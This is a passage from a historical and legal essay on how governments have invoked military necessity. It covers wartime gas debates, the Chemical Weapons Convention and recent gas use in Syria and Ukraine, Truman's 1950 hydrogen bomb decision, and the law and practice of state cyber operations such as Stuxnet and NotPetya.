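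Churchill was unconvinced. He wrote on 29 July that he could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time", and asked for the question to come up again if things got worse. They did not get bad enough. (In 1981 the BBC reported that he had wanted to use anthrax. Julian Lewis' *Churchill's Anthrax Bombs* shows that he had asked only about gas.)

Churchill's first condition resembles a supreme emergency, and by July 1944 Britain was not in one. His second depended on a forecast that nobody on his staff would endorse. The planners had asked what the enemy would do next and whether Britain would be better off afterwards, steps that Holtzendorff's admirals had skipped in 1917.

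### The American debate over Japan

President Roosevelt disliked poison gas. In April 1943, when the British told him of Churchill's offer to Stalin, he saw no point in adding his own warning, according to a memorandum by the State Department official James Dunn (1943). In June he changed his mind and promised publicly, though not by treaty, that the United States would never use such weapons unless its enemies used them first.

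The pressure for the United States to use gas came from the fighting on the Pacific islands, where Japanese soldiers fought from caves and tunnels and American casualties were very high. After about a thousand marines died taking the small atoll of Tarawa in November 1943, the head of the Chemical Warfare Service and some newspapers argued for using gas. In a June 1945 poll, about 40 per cent of Americans approved of gassing the Japanese if it would save American lives.

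Roosevelt died in April 1945 and Germany surrendered in May. On 29 May General George Marshall, the head of the US Army, suggested to Secretary of War Stimson that American troops might use gas against pockets of resistance. He wanted only enough to sicken the defenders, not the deadliest kinds, and thought this no less humane than flamethrowers. Admiral William Leahy, the president's chief of staff, opposed the idea and cited Roosevelt's pledge. The army also had too little gas in the Pacific to start at once. Planners kept studying the use of gas in the invasion of Japan, due that November, until Japan surrendered.

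### Why armies held back

Deterrence is the most common explanation. Churchill wrote in his July minute that the Germans had refrained from using gas only because "they fear the retaliation". Lewis agrees, adding that the Nazis gassed Jews, who could not hit back. The use of gas elsewhere also fits this explanation. Italy gassed the Ethiopians, and Japan used gas many times in China, whose army could not retaliate in kind, but hardly ever against the Americans.

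Germany was deterred partly because Hitler overestimated the Allies' ability to retaliate in kind, a mistake that saved many lives. Germany had made about 12,000 tonnes of the nerve agent tabun, which could kill through the skin, and the Allies had nothing like it. But when Hitler asked about it in 1943, the chemist Otto Ambros told him that the Allies could probably make it too.

Deterrence explains less well why the United States did not use gas. From May 1945 Germany could no longer retaliate, and Japan could not reach American cities. Japan could have gassed American troops or the Chinese, but American planners believed the United States would fare much better in a gas war. Fear of retaliation also did not stop either side from bombing cities, although both had expected such bombing to be horrible.

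Lack of preparation explains part of this. In 1940 no army had enough gas for a long campaign, and contaminated ground would have hindered the German army, which relied on speed and horses. Legro again points to military culture, which he thinks mattered more than stocks, because most officers thought gas did not suit the way they wanted to fight. Vec finds a similar distaste in the First World War, when many soldiers considered gas cruel and unmanly.

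Some leaders, clearly including Roosevelt, also felt an aversion to gas. Churchill had no scruples about it. Hitler cannot have had many, since he ordered the gassing of millions, though people often mention that British gas temporarily blinded him in 1918.

In *The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (1997), the political scientist Richard Price argues instead that states banned gas shells in 1899 before they had any worth using. Gas was therefore already forbidden when it reached the battlefield, and every user felt obliged to make an excuse. Between the wars the public came to expect gas to wipe out whole cities, an exaggeration that set it further apart from ordinary weapons. By 1939 heads of government decided whether to use gas first, while officers could decide to use a new kind of bomb by themselves.

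Britain's 1944 decision not to use gas counts against the theory that the taboo alone prevented its use, because Churchill rejected the moral argument and his planners ignored it. But the taboo may have had its effect earlier. An army that never expects permission to use a weapon does not train with it or stockpile it where it might be needed, so in a crisis its planners can truthfully report that the weapon would not help. Deterrence and good masks seem enough to explain why nobody used gas in Europe, but American restraint in the last months of the war against Japan is hard to explain without Roosevelt's promise not to use gas first and the aversion to gas behind it.

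### Iraq

Iraq ratified the Geneva Protocol in 1931, with the usual reservation. After invading Iran in 1980, it lost ground to a larger army that attacked in waves, and it turned to chemical weapons. It used tear gas effectively in 1982, then mustard gas in 1983 and tabun in 1984, the first use of a nerve agent in battle. UN investigators confirmed the use of both mustard gas and tabun in March 1984. In 1986 the Security Council condemned Iraq by name but imposed no penalty. The United States and several European governments preferred an Iraqi victory to an Iranian one.

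On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just entered. The attack killed up to 5,000 people, most of them civilians. Iran never retaliated with chemical weapons on any significant scale.

For years Iraq denied using gas, but its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it in July 1988 during a visit to West Germany. He claimed that Iran had used it first, for which there is little evidence, and said that a country facing invasion had a right to defend itself. He was justifying the gas as both reprisal and necessity, much as the Germans had in 1915. The gas probably helped Iraq militarily, above all in the 1988 offensives that led Iran to accept a ceasefire.

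### Never under any circumstances

Governments had been negotiating a complete ban in Geneva since long before the Iran-Iraq War, which gave them a reason to finish. They opened the Chemical Weapons Convention for signature in January 1993, and it entered into force in 1997. Marauhn (2014) describes a century-long movement from bans on use alone to a nearly universal prohibition. The Convention added a limit on development to the rules on gas. Its 193 parties may not develop, make, acquire, keep, transfer or use chemical weapons.

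Each party to the Chemical Weapons Convention promises "never under any circumstances" to develop, stockpile or use chemical weapons, which rules out the exceptions that earlier governments had relied on. A party may not use gas even in retaliation, a right that some states had kept through reservations to the Geneva Protocol. There is no participation clause, so the ban also protects states outside the Convention. It applies in civil wars and emergencies, and parties may not make reservations. Since no party may keep a stockpile, none would have the means to retaliate. International inspectors watched the parties destroy more than 72,000 tonnes of declared agents, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023.

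The declaration of 1899 prohibited only weapons whose "sole object" was to spread gas. The Convention instead treats every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. A waterworks may therefore keep chlorine to treat its water, although chlorine counts as a chemical weapon when it is put in a bomb.

A state can still withdraw from the Chemical Weapons Convention if it declares that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. This leaves room for a claim of military necessity, but the state must give ninety days' notice, which would alert other governments to its intentions.

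Tear gas was the hardest question. The United States had used thousands of tonnes of CS, a strong tear gas, in Vietnam. It defended CS as humane, but its troops also used it to drive fighters out of bunkers into the open, where artillery and rifles could kill them. In 1975 President Gerald Ford renounced the first use of such agents in war except for certain defensive purposes that save lives, such as rescuing a downed pilot, but many other governments wanted no exceptions.

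The Convention bars parties from using riot-control agents "as a method of warfare" but lets police use them against rioters. Negotiators did not define "method of warfare", and the United States has kept Ford's exceptions. The Convention bans this mild weapon in war, where bullets are legal, because its use can lead to the use of deadlier gases. French tear gas gave Germany an excuse for its own gas attacks in 1915, and Iraq went from tear gas to nerve agents in two years. A soldier under attack also cannot quickly tell which kind of gas he is breathing.

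### Syria

On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a group of suburbs of Damascus, and killed at least hundreds of civilians. President Bashar al-Assad's government blamed the rebels. Syria had not joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. After the United States threatened air strikes, it agreed with Russia on a plan under which Syria joined the Convention and gave up its stocks. Inspectors removed about 1,300 tonnes.

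The attacks continued, mostly with chlorine, which any country can buy. In 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN team that had been assigning responsibility for them. The members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Convention, then voted to let the organisation name the users. Its investigators have since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one that killed 43 people at Douma in April 2018. In a statement to the OPCW, Ukraine (2026) welcomed their fifth report, on an incident at Kafr Zeita. Assad's government denied every attack until it fell in December 2024. It never argued that it needed the weapons, though it was fighting for survival and used them on areas its army was struggling to take.

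### Russia in Ukraine

On 1 May 2024 the US State Department said that Russia had used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, against Ukrainian troops, and had used riot-control agents as a method of warfare. The department said the motive was probably to dislodge the Ukrainians from their positions, according to *U.S. Accuses Russia of Chemical Weapons Use in Ukraine* (Rozei, 2024).

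OPCW laboratories have since confirmed part of this. Ukrinform's *OPCW finds traces of toxic chemical in Russian grenade fragments* reported that the organisation first found CS in samples from an incident near Illinka on 20 September 2024. A later case is better documented. According to the OPCW's *Report of the Technical Assistance Visit on the Activities Carried Out* (2025), Ukrainian border guards near Mariivka shot at an approaching drone on 28 February 2025 and found two gas grenades beside the wreck. Two laboratories separately detected CS in the grenades and the soil. Because Ukrainian investigators had collected the samples, the inspectors checked the records, the video files and the accounts of six people involved, and found the chain of custody intact. Their summary does not name the side that sent the drone.

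The evidence that Russia has used chloropicrin in Ukraine comes from governments. The United States (2025) told the OPCW that an American laboratory had found chloropicrin and CS in a mask filter from an attack in November 2024. The Dutch Ministry of Defence's *Russia further intensifies its use of chemical weapons in Ukraine* (2025) reports the joint conclusion of Dutch and German intelligence that Russian troops now use both as standard practice, with the support of their military leaders. This conclusion agrees with the American finding, though all three governments back Ukraine.

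According to the same Dutch statement, Ukraine attributed at least three deaths directly to chemicals in more than 9,000 attacks. Many more soldiers died when the gas forced them out of cover and Russian troops killed them with ordinary weapons.

In November 2026 Ukraine sent the OPCW's members its own report on the September 2024 incident. The Associated Press, as summarised in Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026), called it the first investigation to link the gas to the Russian military. The investigators relied partly on a video from a pro-Russian Telegram channel that shows a grenade falling on Ukrainian troops. On 25 November officials from 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop and asked the OPCW to identify those responsible, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt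 alleged use* (2026).

Russia's representative, Vladimir Tarabrin, replied that the report relied on a fabricated post from a defunct channel, according to Vivdych's *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (2026). In July 2026 Tarabrin accused Ukraine in turn, telling the OPCW that smoke grenades containing chloropicrin had turned up in Ukrainian positions, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *Россия представила ОЗХО новую информацию о нарушении Украиной Конвенции о химоружии* (2026). Ukraine denies possessing chemical weapons or using riot-control agents in battle.

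Russia, like Syria, has not claimed that military necessity entitles it to use gas, nor has it openly defended tear gas as a humane alternative, as the United States did in Vietnam. A government that denies using gas disputes the facts but not the rule. Such denials are a sign of how strong the rule has become, but denial is also easier than pleading necessity, because accusers must then prove who used the gas. Russia has faced some diplomatic consequences, and in November 2025 it again failed to win a seat on the OPCW's Executive Council, as Ukrinform's *Ukraine elected to OPCW Executive Council, Russia fails again* reported. Ukraine's count of chemical attacks rose from about 4,600 in November 2024 to more than 14,000 two years later.

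## The hydrogen bomb decision of 1950

In October 1949 a committee of scientists advised the American government not to develop the hydrogen bomb, which nobody had yet built. Three months later President Harry Truman decided to go ahead because the Soviet Union could build the bomb too. The United States was at peace, so this is an unusually clear example of a government claiming that an arms race made a weapon necessary.

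### The fear of a German bomb

The United States had already built one weapon because it feared a rival would get it first. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission, the splitting of heavy atoms, in December 1938, and physicists who had fled Germany thought their former colleagues might use it to build a bomb. President Roosevelt approved the American effort in October 1941. In 1942 Germany decided against a serious attempt. The historian David Holloway explains how in *David Holloway's Interview* (2018). When the armaments minister, Albert Speer, asked the physicist Werner Heisenberg what he needed, Heisenberg named such a small sum that Speer concluded the scientists were not eager to build a bomb.

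The Americans learned only in November 1944 that Germany was not close to a bomb, when the Alsos Mission, a team that followed the Allied armies to investigate the German program, captured papers in Strasbourg. Work on the American bomb continued at full speed. By then the government wanted it for the war against Japan, and some officials hoped it would help them in dealing with Stalin. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project because its original purpose was gone, but almost none of his colleagues followed. The fear of a German bomb had been reasonable in 1941, but nobody in authority reconsidered the decision to build an American one when that fear turned out to be wrong.

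After the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin made a Soviet bomb his highest priority, and the Soviet Union tested one in August 1949. Most atomic scientists had predicted in 1945 that the Soviets would need four or five years, but Congress and most officials were astonished.

### The General Advisory Committee's advice

An atomic bomb gets its energy from fission. A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fuse. Deuterium is cheap, and a designer can add more of it to make a bigger explosion, so the weapon's power has no natural upper limit. American scientists called it "the Super" and had worked on the theory since 1942 without much urgency.

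On 5 October 1949 Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, proposed an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb. The commission consulted its scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of the Los Alamos laboratory. The committee reported on 30 October (General Advisory Committee, 1949), and none of the eight members present supported an all-out programme. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. But they expected it to devastate hundreds of square miles, and so to kill more civilians than attacking any military target would require.

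The committee opposed only the Super. It wanted more fissionable material, more atomic weapons for the battlefield, and a test of the "booster", a small fusion reaction that makes a fission bomb more efficient.

Six members, including Oppenheimer and James Conant, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally. Conant had helped choose the kind of target for the atomic bomb in 1945. The six wrote that the Super might become "a weapon of genocide" and that American restraint could set an example by putting some limit on the totality of war. They argued that if the Russians built it anyway and used it, the United States could retaliate just as effectively with atomic bombs.

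Enrico Fermi, who had built the first nuclear reactor, and I. I. Rabi signed a separate statement that called the weapon "necessarily an evil thing considered in any light". But they tied American restraint to an agreement, proposing that Truman invite other nations to join a solemn pledge not to develop it. The pledge would need no inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a design worked without exploding one. The United States could probably detect the explosion from a distance, as it had just done with the Soviet atomic test. Fermi later said, in testimony reprinted in *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer* (Polenberg, 2002), that he had wanted to "outlaw the thing before it was born".

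### The case for building it

The commissioners split three to two against development. Their chairman, David Lilienthal, reported their views to Truman on 9 November in a memorandum, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (Lilienthal, 1949). The two commissioners in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, recommended first approaching the Soviet government in secret about controlling weapons of mass destruction, and building the bomb only if that failed.

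Strauss left this step out of his own *Letter to President Harry S Truman* (1949), written on 25 November. He argued that the bomb was probably feasible, that the Russians were able to make it, and that "a government of atheists" would not refrain on moral grounds. He doubted that the Kremlin would believe an American promise not to build it, and he thought that reversing such a promise later might look like a declaration of hostile intent. He also warned that a Soviet project might already be well along.

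The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) had reached much the same conclusion two days earlier. They argued that sole Soviet possession of the bomb would be "intolerable" and that an American decision to abstain would not stop anyone else from developing it. They saw an "imperative necessity" to find out whether the weapon was feasible, and held that these considerations outweighed any moral objection. They did not ask for a crash programme.

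Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, attacked a weak point in the scientists' case against the Super in a letter to Truman of about 5,000 words. He asked why they objected to the Super in particular if it could do no more than existing bombs, and how its military value could be doubtful if it was a wholly new order of weapon. He calculated that 143 atomic bombs would equal one Super that destroyed 1,000 square miles. He also saw no moral line between one large explosion and many smaller ones, and cited the deaths in Hamburg, Tokyo and Hiroshima. Churchill had reasoned the same way about gas in 1944. Once governments had accepted the bombing of cities, they could use it as a precedent against limits on other weapons.

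McMahon rejected the Fermi and Rabi proposal as "a mere paper pledge". The United States had spent three years insisting on strict international control of atomic energy, and he thought it absurd to ask for less now. He had also heard that distant instruments might not recognise a fusion explosion. Even if they did, he saw no use in learning of a Soviet success if the United States was far behind.

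The physicist Edward Teller, who had been the leading advocate of the Super for years, thought it was a fairly ordinary technical problem that the Russians could solve too. Hans Bethe, who had led the theorists at Los Alamos, disagreed. *“Different minds” in the jigsaw puzzle of H-bomb story* (Gorelik, 2020) reproduces their secret 1952 assessments. Bethe called the successful American design largely an accidental discovery and argued that a public American effort would only push the Russians to work harder. Teller replied that the Russians might well be ahead.

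### Truman's decision

Truman asked Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him. The three met only twice, partly because Johnson and Lilienthal got on so badly. Acheson consulted Oppenheimer and Conant but could not see why an American example would persuade Stalin. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson, reconstructed the process in The New York Review of Books in 1982 and found that neither Oppenheimer nor Conant ever gave a solid reason. By 19 January Truman had told Acheson that the Joint Chiefs' position "made good sense".

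On 31 January 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes, the three advisers recommended that Truman go ahead. He asked whether the Russians could do it, and they all nodded. "In that case," he said, "we have no choice." His public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) announced less than he had decided, presenting the work as a continuation of existing research that would go on until the world had a satisfactory plan for international control. In March he secretly ordered an all-out effort.

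Truman felt pressure at home as well. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* quotes his complaint of "being blitzed into the thing by the military establishment", but adds that he had little real doubt. The historian Alex Wellerstein, whose 2025 book on Truman is discussed in S-USIH's *Book Review*, also stresses anti-communist pressure. China had just become communist, and McMahon had hinted that Congress would react badly to a refusal.

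Bundy thinks Truman chose correctly between the two options his advisers debated, renouncing the bomb unilaterally or building it. The Fermi and Rabi proposal had reached Truman in the commission's memorandum, which summarised it in one sentence and attached the committee's report. But Bundy found no sign that Truman's advisers ever studied it, and secrecy prevented anyone outside the government from taking it up. Bundy thinks it could easily have become a ban on testing fusion weapons, under which both countries could have continued theoretical work. In 1952 the scientist Vannevar Bush took a similar idea to Acheson, urging that the United States not carry out its first such test, but Acheson thought the programme could no longer be stopped.

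### The tests of 1952, 1953 and 1955

In 1950, calculations by the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam showed that the design the advocates had wanted to rush into production would not work. In 1951 Ulam and Teller found a different design, in which an atomic bomb compresses the fusion fuel before igniting it. Oppenheimer later said that the new design was "technically so sweet" that there was no arguing about it.

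The United States tested this design on 1 November 1952 in the Marshall Islands. The device, code-named Mike, exploded with the force of about 10 million tons of TNT (10 megatons), several hundred times that of the Hiroshima bomb. With its refrigeration equipment it weighed about 80 tons, so no aircraft could have carried it. In March 1954 the United States tested a version that could be developed into an aircraft weapon.

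On 12 August 1953, the Soviet Union exploded its first fusion device, the "Layercake", which Andrei Sakharov had invented in 1948. It yielded almost half a megaton and could be dropped from an aircraft, according to *The secret of the Soviet hydrogen bomb* (Wellerstein and Geist, 2017). But it could not be scaled up indefinitely, as the American Mike device could, and the Americans had already tested an ordinary fission bomb of half a megaton in November 1952. The Soviet Union did not test a true superbomb, in which a small fission explosion can set off an arbitrarily large fusion explosion, until 22 November 1955.

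Advocates of the hydrogen bomb were right that the Soviet government was pursuing it. Gorelik dates the Soviet crash programme to June 1948, well before Truman's decision, after a report from the spy Klaus Fuchs had alarmed Stalin. But Strauss and Teller overestimated its progress. At the end of 1953, Soviet scientists were still working on the old American design that Fuchs had passed to them. Bethe had suggested in 1952 that they might be wasting their effort this way.

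### Would waiting have cost anything?

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* (1975), Herbert York, a physicist who had directed the Livermore weapons laboratory, considered what would have happened if the United States had followed the committee's advice and the Soviet Union had ignored the American example. In his scenario, the Soviet test of August 1953 would have set off an American crash programme. American scientists would have had better computers than in 1950, more theoretical work to build on, and the results of the booster test. York estimated that they would have tested a superbomb between September 1955 and April 1956.

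| York's scenario | First American superbomb | First Soviet superbomb |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable, if the US had waited | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible, if the US had waited | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

York thought a Soviet delay was likely because Mike had shown Soviet scientists that a much better design existed, and its fallout may have given them clues. The evidence for this is mixed. A month after Mike, Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the Soviet project, cited reports of an American test when he demanded every effort on the Layercake. So Mike spurred the Soviet programme, but to work on a device it was already developing. Soviet scientists later said they had learned nothing useful from the fallout.

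But York's argument does not depend on a delay. Even in his worst case, the two countries would have tested superbombs within months of each other, and building a usable stockpile after a test takes years. Meanwhile the Americans would have had the 500-kiloton bomb and a far larger arsenal. By later estimates, the United States had more than 1,000 atomic bombs in 1953 and the Soviet Union had little more than 100.

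Bundy found this persuasive technically, but he thought a president who had abstained would have suffered terrible political damage at home after an apparent Soviet breakthrough. That is probably true, but it concerns Truman's career and his party more than the survival of the country. York also had the benefit of hindsight. In 1950 Truman knew roughly how many bombs the United States had, but he also knew that American intelligence had recently misjudged the timing of the Soviet bomb by years.

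The usual reply to the committee is that Stalin would not have held back. Sakharov wrote in 1989, in a passage Gorelik quotes, that Stalin and Beria would have taken any American pause for a trick or for "a manifestation of stupidity or weakness", and would have exploited it. He concluded that his American colleagues had treated Teller unfairly. According to a summary on the website Amok Dispatch, Holloway also doubts in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) that the Soviet Union would have reciprocated American restraint. Holloway said in his interview that he began the book hoping, like the physicist Niels Bohr, that the two countries might have treated the atomic bomb as a common threat, and finished it thinking that Stalin would have wanted his own in any case.

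This badly weakens the majority's hope of leading by example. It does little to weaken York's argument, which already assumed that Stalin would go ahead. It also does not settle how Stalin would have responded to the Fermi and Rabi proposal. He might well have refused, or accepted and prepared a test in secret. But the American government could have found out with little sacrifice, and it could have continued its own theoretical work in either case. One of McMahon's objections also proved wrong, since American monitors did recognise that the Soviet explosion of August 1953 was partly a fusion explosion.

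### The limits that came later

Stalin died in March 1953, before either country had a hydrogen bomb in service. York thought that Eisenhower and Nikita Khrushchev, who came to power that year, were more serious about limits than Truman and Stalin, and that a few years' delay might have given them a chance. Both governments began to discuss a test ban after fallout from the American test of March 1954 sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat and caused worldwide protest.

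The Soviet Union, the United States and Britain stopped testing in 1958 while they negotiated. In July 1961 Khrushchev told a meeting at the Kremlin that he would resume testing. AIP's *Nuclear Testing & Conscience* reports that only Sakharov objected openly, arguing that new tests would yield little technically and damage international security. That October the Soviet Union exploded a bomb of about 50 megatons, the largest ever.

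Eisenhower had offered a ban on atmospheric tests alone in 1959, and Khrushchev had refused it. By 1963 Khrushchev had completed a large series of tests, come close to war over Cuba and quarrelled with China, and President Kennedy had completed a test series too. The two leaders still could not agree on a total ban, because the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviet Union would allow three. In August 1963 the two countries and Britain signed a treaty that banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could monitor the other's tests from outside its territory. Fermi and Rabi had relied on the same kind of monitoring in 1949.

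The treaty greatly reduced fallout but did not stop the development of hydrogen bombs. The United States and the Soviet Union moved their tests underground and carried out more of them after 1963 than before. France and China refused to sign, and each had tested a hydrogen bomb by 1968. In 1974 the Americans and Soviets agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons. They observed the limit but did not ratify the agreement until 1990. A treaty banning all nuclear tests followed in 1996 but has never entered into force. The United States signed it without ratifying it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023, saying it wanted to be on equal terms with the Americans.

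## Cyber operations

A cyber operation is an attempt to spy on, disrupt or damage another party's computers, or the equipment they control, by electronic means. No arms control treaty limits such operations. Hackers can stay in a foreign power company's network for years without anyone noticing, whereas seismographs around the world can detect an underground nuclear test. The hackers' government can also deny sending them. So governments have rarely had to argue in public that necessity entitled them to break a limit on hacking. They have mostly kept quiet or interpreted the limits narrowly.

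### The norms of 2015

Existing international law applies to hacking. The UN Charter forbids the use of force, and a separate rule forbids coercing another state in its own affairs. In war, armed forces may not attack civilian objects, whether by computer or with bombs. As *Beyond Self-Defense and Countermeasures*, an article in the Texas Law Review, explains, a victim may use force in self-defence if a cyber operation amounts to an armed attack, but few operations do. The victim may respond to lesser operations with countermeasures, the peacetime equivalent of reprisals, which must stop short of force. It has to show that a state was responsible, which can take years.

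In 2015 experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, Russia and China, agreed at the UN on eleven voluntary norms. The best known, as worded in ICT4Peace's *Recommendations contained in paragraph 13 of the 2015 report* (2021), is that a state should not conduct or knowingly support activity "contrary to its obligations under international law" that intentionally damages critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, or impairs its use. The United States had been promoting a similar norm for peacetime, though a power station can be a lawful target in wartime. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2015 GGE Report* counts the 2015 norm's adoption as an American success.

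The phrase about international law weakens the norm. The summary that the United Nations (2015) printed with the report leaves the phrase out, so it reads like a plain ban on damaging infrastructure. With the phrase, the norm covers only what international law already forbids, and states disagree about what that is. France holds that breaking into French systems can violate its sovereignty. The British attorney general, Jeremy Wright, said in 2018 that he was not persuaded that sovereignty creates a specific rule against hacking. Paul Ney, the Pentagon's general counsel, took a similar view in 2020. If they are right, a state can hack a foreign power company without violating international law, as long as it stops short of coercion and force.

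The norm also covers only damage and impairment, so a state that breaks in and waits, ready to cause damage later, can say it has complied. In 2021 another group of experts, working for the United Nations, tried to promote common understandings of the norms but left each state to decide which of its own infrastructure counts as critical.

### The plea of necessity

A state that has breached an obligation can still plead necessity. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, set out the conditions in Article 25 of its Articles on State Responsibility (2001). The act must be the only way to safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril, and must not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which the obligation is owed or of the international community. A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the situation or if the obligation excludes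 the plea, as the Chemical Weapons Convention presumably does.

These conditions are much stricter than those of Kriegsraison, and the state does not make the final decision on whether it has met them. In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected a plea of necessity from Hungary, which had abandoned a dam project it shared with Slovakia on the Danube because it feared environmental damage. The judges accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but they found the danger too uncertain and thought Hungary had other ways of dealing with it.

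Rule 26 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), a restatement of the law by independent experts led by Michael Schmitt, applies the plea of necessity to cyber operations. The plea may be useful to states that have been hacked because they can invoke it without knowing who is responsible. They may act against criminals who work for no state, or against computers in a country that has done nothing wrong. Norway gives the example of stopping an attack that runs through infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

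CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, a page from the NATO-accredited cyber defence centre in Tallinn, lists eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. The United States and Britain are not among them. The Dutch government counts the electricity grid, water supply and banking system as essential interests, and requires a threat that outsiders could verify and that goes beyond inconvenience. Germany would allow a state to act before it has established where an attack came from or how much harm it could do. France would keep its measures peaceful, and Sweden expects the plea to succeed only rarely.

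*The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies* (Lahmann, 2023) connects the growing interest in such responses with hostile operations and the 2018 American strategy. It finds that basic questions about the plea of necessity remain open even as more governments endorse it. They may stay open for some time, because no government seems to have publicly invoked the plea to justify a cyber operation.

### Stuxnet and the directive of 2012

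In 2010 security researchers discovered Stuxnet, a program that had damaged centrifuges at Natanz, where Iran was enriching uranium. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that the program had caused problems with a limited number of them. In June 2012 David Sanger of The New York Times reported that the United States and Israel had built Stuxnet in an operation that began under President George W. Bush and continued under President Barack Obama. Neither government has officially acknowledged the operation.

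By Sanger's account, the officials behind Stuxnet reasoned from necessity. They wanted to delay an Iranian bomb and hoped to persuade Israel not to bomb the site. Sabotage that killed nobody compares well with an air raid. But because nobody admitted the operation, nobody had to show that the danger was imminent or that sabotage was the only way to meet it. The first Tallinn Manual treats Stuxnet as a use of force, which would have made the operation even harder to excuse.

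American officials thought they had set Iran's nuclear programme back by eighteen months to two years. Outside analysts were more sceptical, since Iran's output of enriched uranium hardly fell. Stuxnet also escaped from Natanz and infected around 100,000 computers, most of them in Iran. Sanger reported Obama had worried that any American admission would help other countries justify attacks. The United States had made no such admission when Iranian hackers began disrupting the websites of American banks in 2011. In 2012 an attack widely blamed on Iran wiped tens of thousands of computers at the Saudi state oil company.

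In October 2012 Obama signed Presidential Policy Directive 20, *U.S. Cyber Operations Policy*. Agencies needed his specific approval for any operation likely to have significant consequences, such as deaths, serious damage or retaliation against the United States. The directive also ordered officials to identify foreign targets for possible attack. It was top secret, and the public learned its contents only because Edward Snowden, a National Security Agency contractor, leaked it in 2013.

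### Ukraine's power grid and NotPetya

On 23 December 2015 the UN General Assembly called on its members to be guided by the new norms. The same day, hackers cut off electricity in western Ukraine. Martin Libicki of the RAND Corporation, quoted in The Christian Science Monitor, said 225,000 people lost power for six hours, and joked that a Washington electricity company used to cause outages that large easily. A year later hackers blacked out part of Kyiv for about an hour. The Jackson School of International Studies thinks the 2015 campaign was as much about learning as about causing a single blackout.

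These attacks fit the norm's description almost exactly, because the hackers intentionally interrupted a civilian service outside the fighting in eastern Ukraine. American prosecutors took nearly five years to charge six Russian military intelligence officers with the two attacks. Russia denied involvement and has never argued that the attacks were necessary or that the norm allowed them.

The same indictment covered NotPetya, the malicious program that spread from Ukraine on 27 June 2017. It looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays, but it destroyed data whether or not anyone paid. It crippled Ukrainian banks and ministries, then companies around the world, including the Danish shipping line Maersk, the American drug maker Merck and even the Russian state oil company Rosneft. Tom Bossert, formerly President Trump's homeland security adviser, told Wired that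 the White House put the total damage at more than $10 billion. That estimate is rough, but the larger companies' own figures make it plausible, with Maersk alone reporting losses of up to $300 million.

In February 2018 the White House blamed the Russian military for "the most destructive and costly cyber-attack in history". Russia denied this too. The British government said the attack showed disregard for Ukrainian sovereignty, but three months later Wright gave the speech in which he doubted that sovereignty imposes any specific rule on hacking. His reading left Britain's own hackers more freedom, but it weakened the obvious legal complaint against Russia. Merck's insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded warlike acts. Courts in New Jersey decided the exclusion did not cover NotPetya.

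### Persistent engagement

By 2018 many American officials thought that restraint had failed. Russia had interfered in the 2016 election and released the NotPetya malware, and China had stolen commercial secrets for years. None of this was serious enough to start a war over, so the attackers faced few consequences. General Paul Nakasone, who took charge of US Cyber Command that year, told senators at his confirmation hearing that America's adversaries did not fear it.

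Cyber Command adopted a doctrine called persistent engagement, which the Pentagon paired with the slogan "defend forward". American hackers would continuously confront adversaries inside foreign networks and disrupt attacks before they reached the United States. The political scientists Michael Fischerkeller and Richard Harknett supplied much of the theory. They argued that deterrence depends on threatening a response to a future attack, which makes little sense when attacks never stop, and that a state that waits lets its rivals choose when and where to compete. They expected constant contact to teach each side, over time, which actions the other would tolerate.

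In August 2018 Trump replaced Obama's directive with National Security Presidential Memorandum 13. CyberScoop reported at the time that critics of the old process thought it delayed operations unnecessarily, while its defenders valued it as a way to think through all possible repercussions. According to MeriTalk, Ney said the new memorandum let the president delegate "well-defined authorities" to the defence secretary for urgent operations. Congress did not see the document for more than a year. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for its release, said after reading it that he was more confident the necessary checks were in place.

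Congress helped that summer by passing a law that classed secret military cyber operations as traditional military activity. This left the rules for covert action unchanged but exempted these operations from the requirements that the president sign a written finding and inform the intelligence committees.

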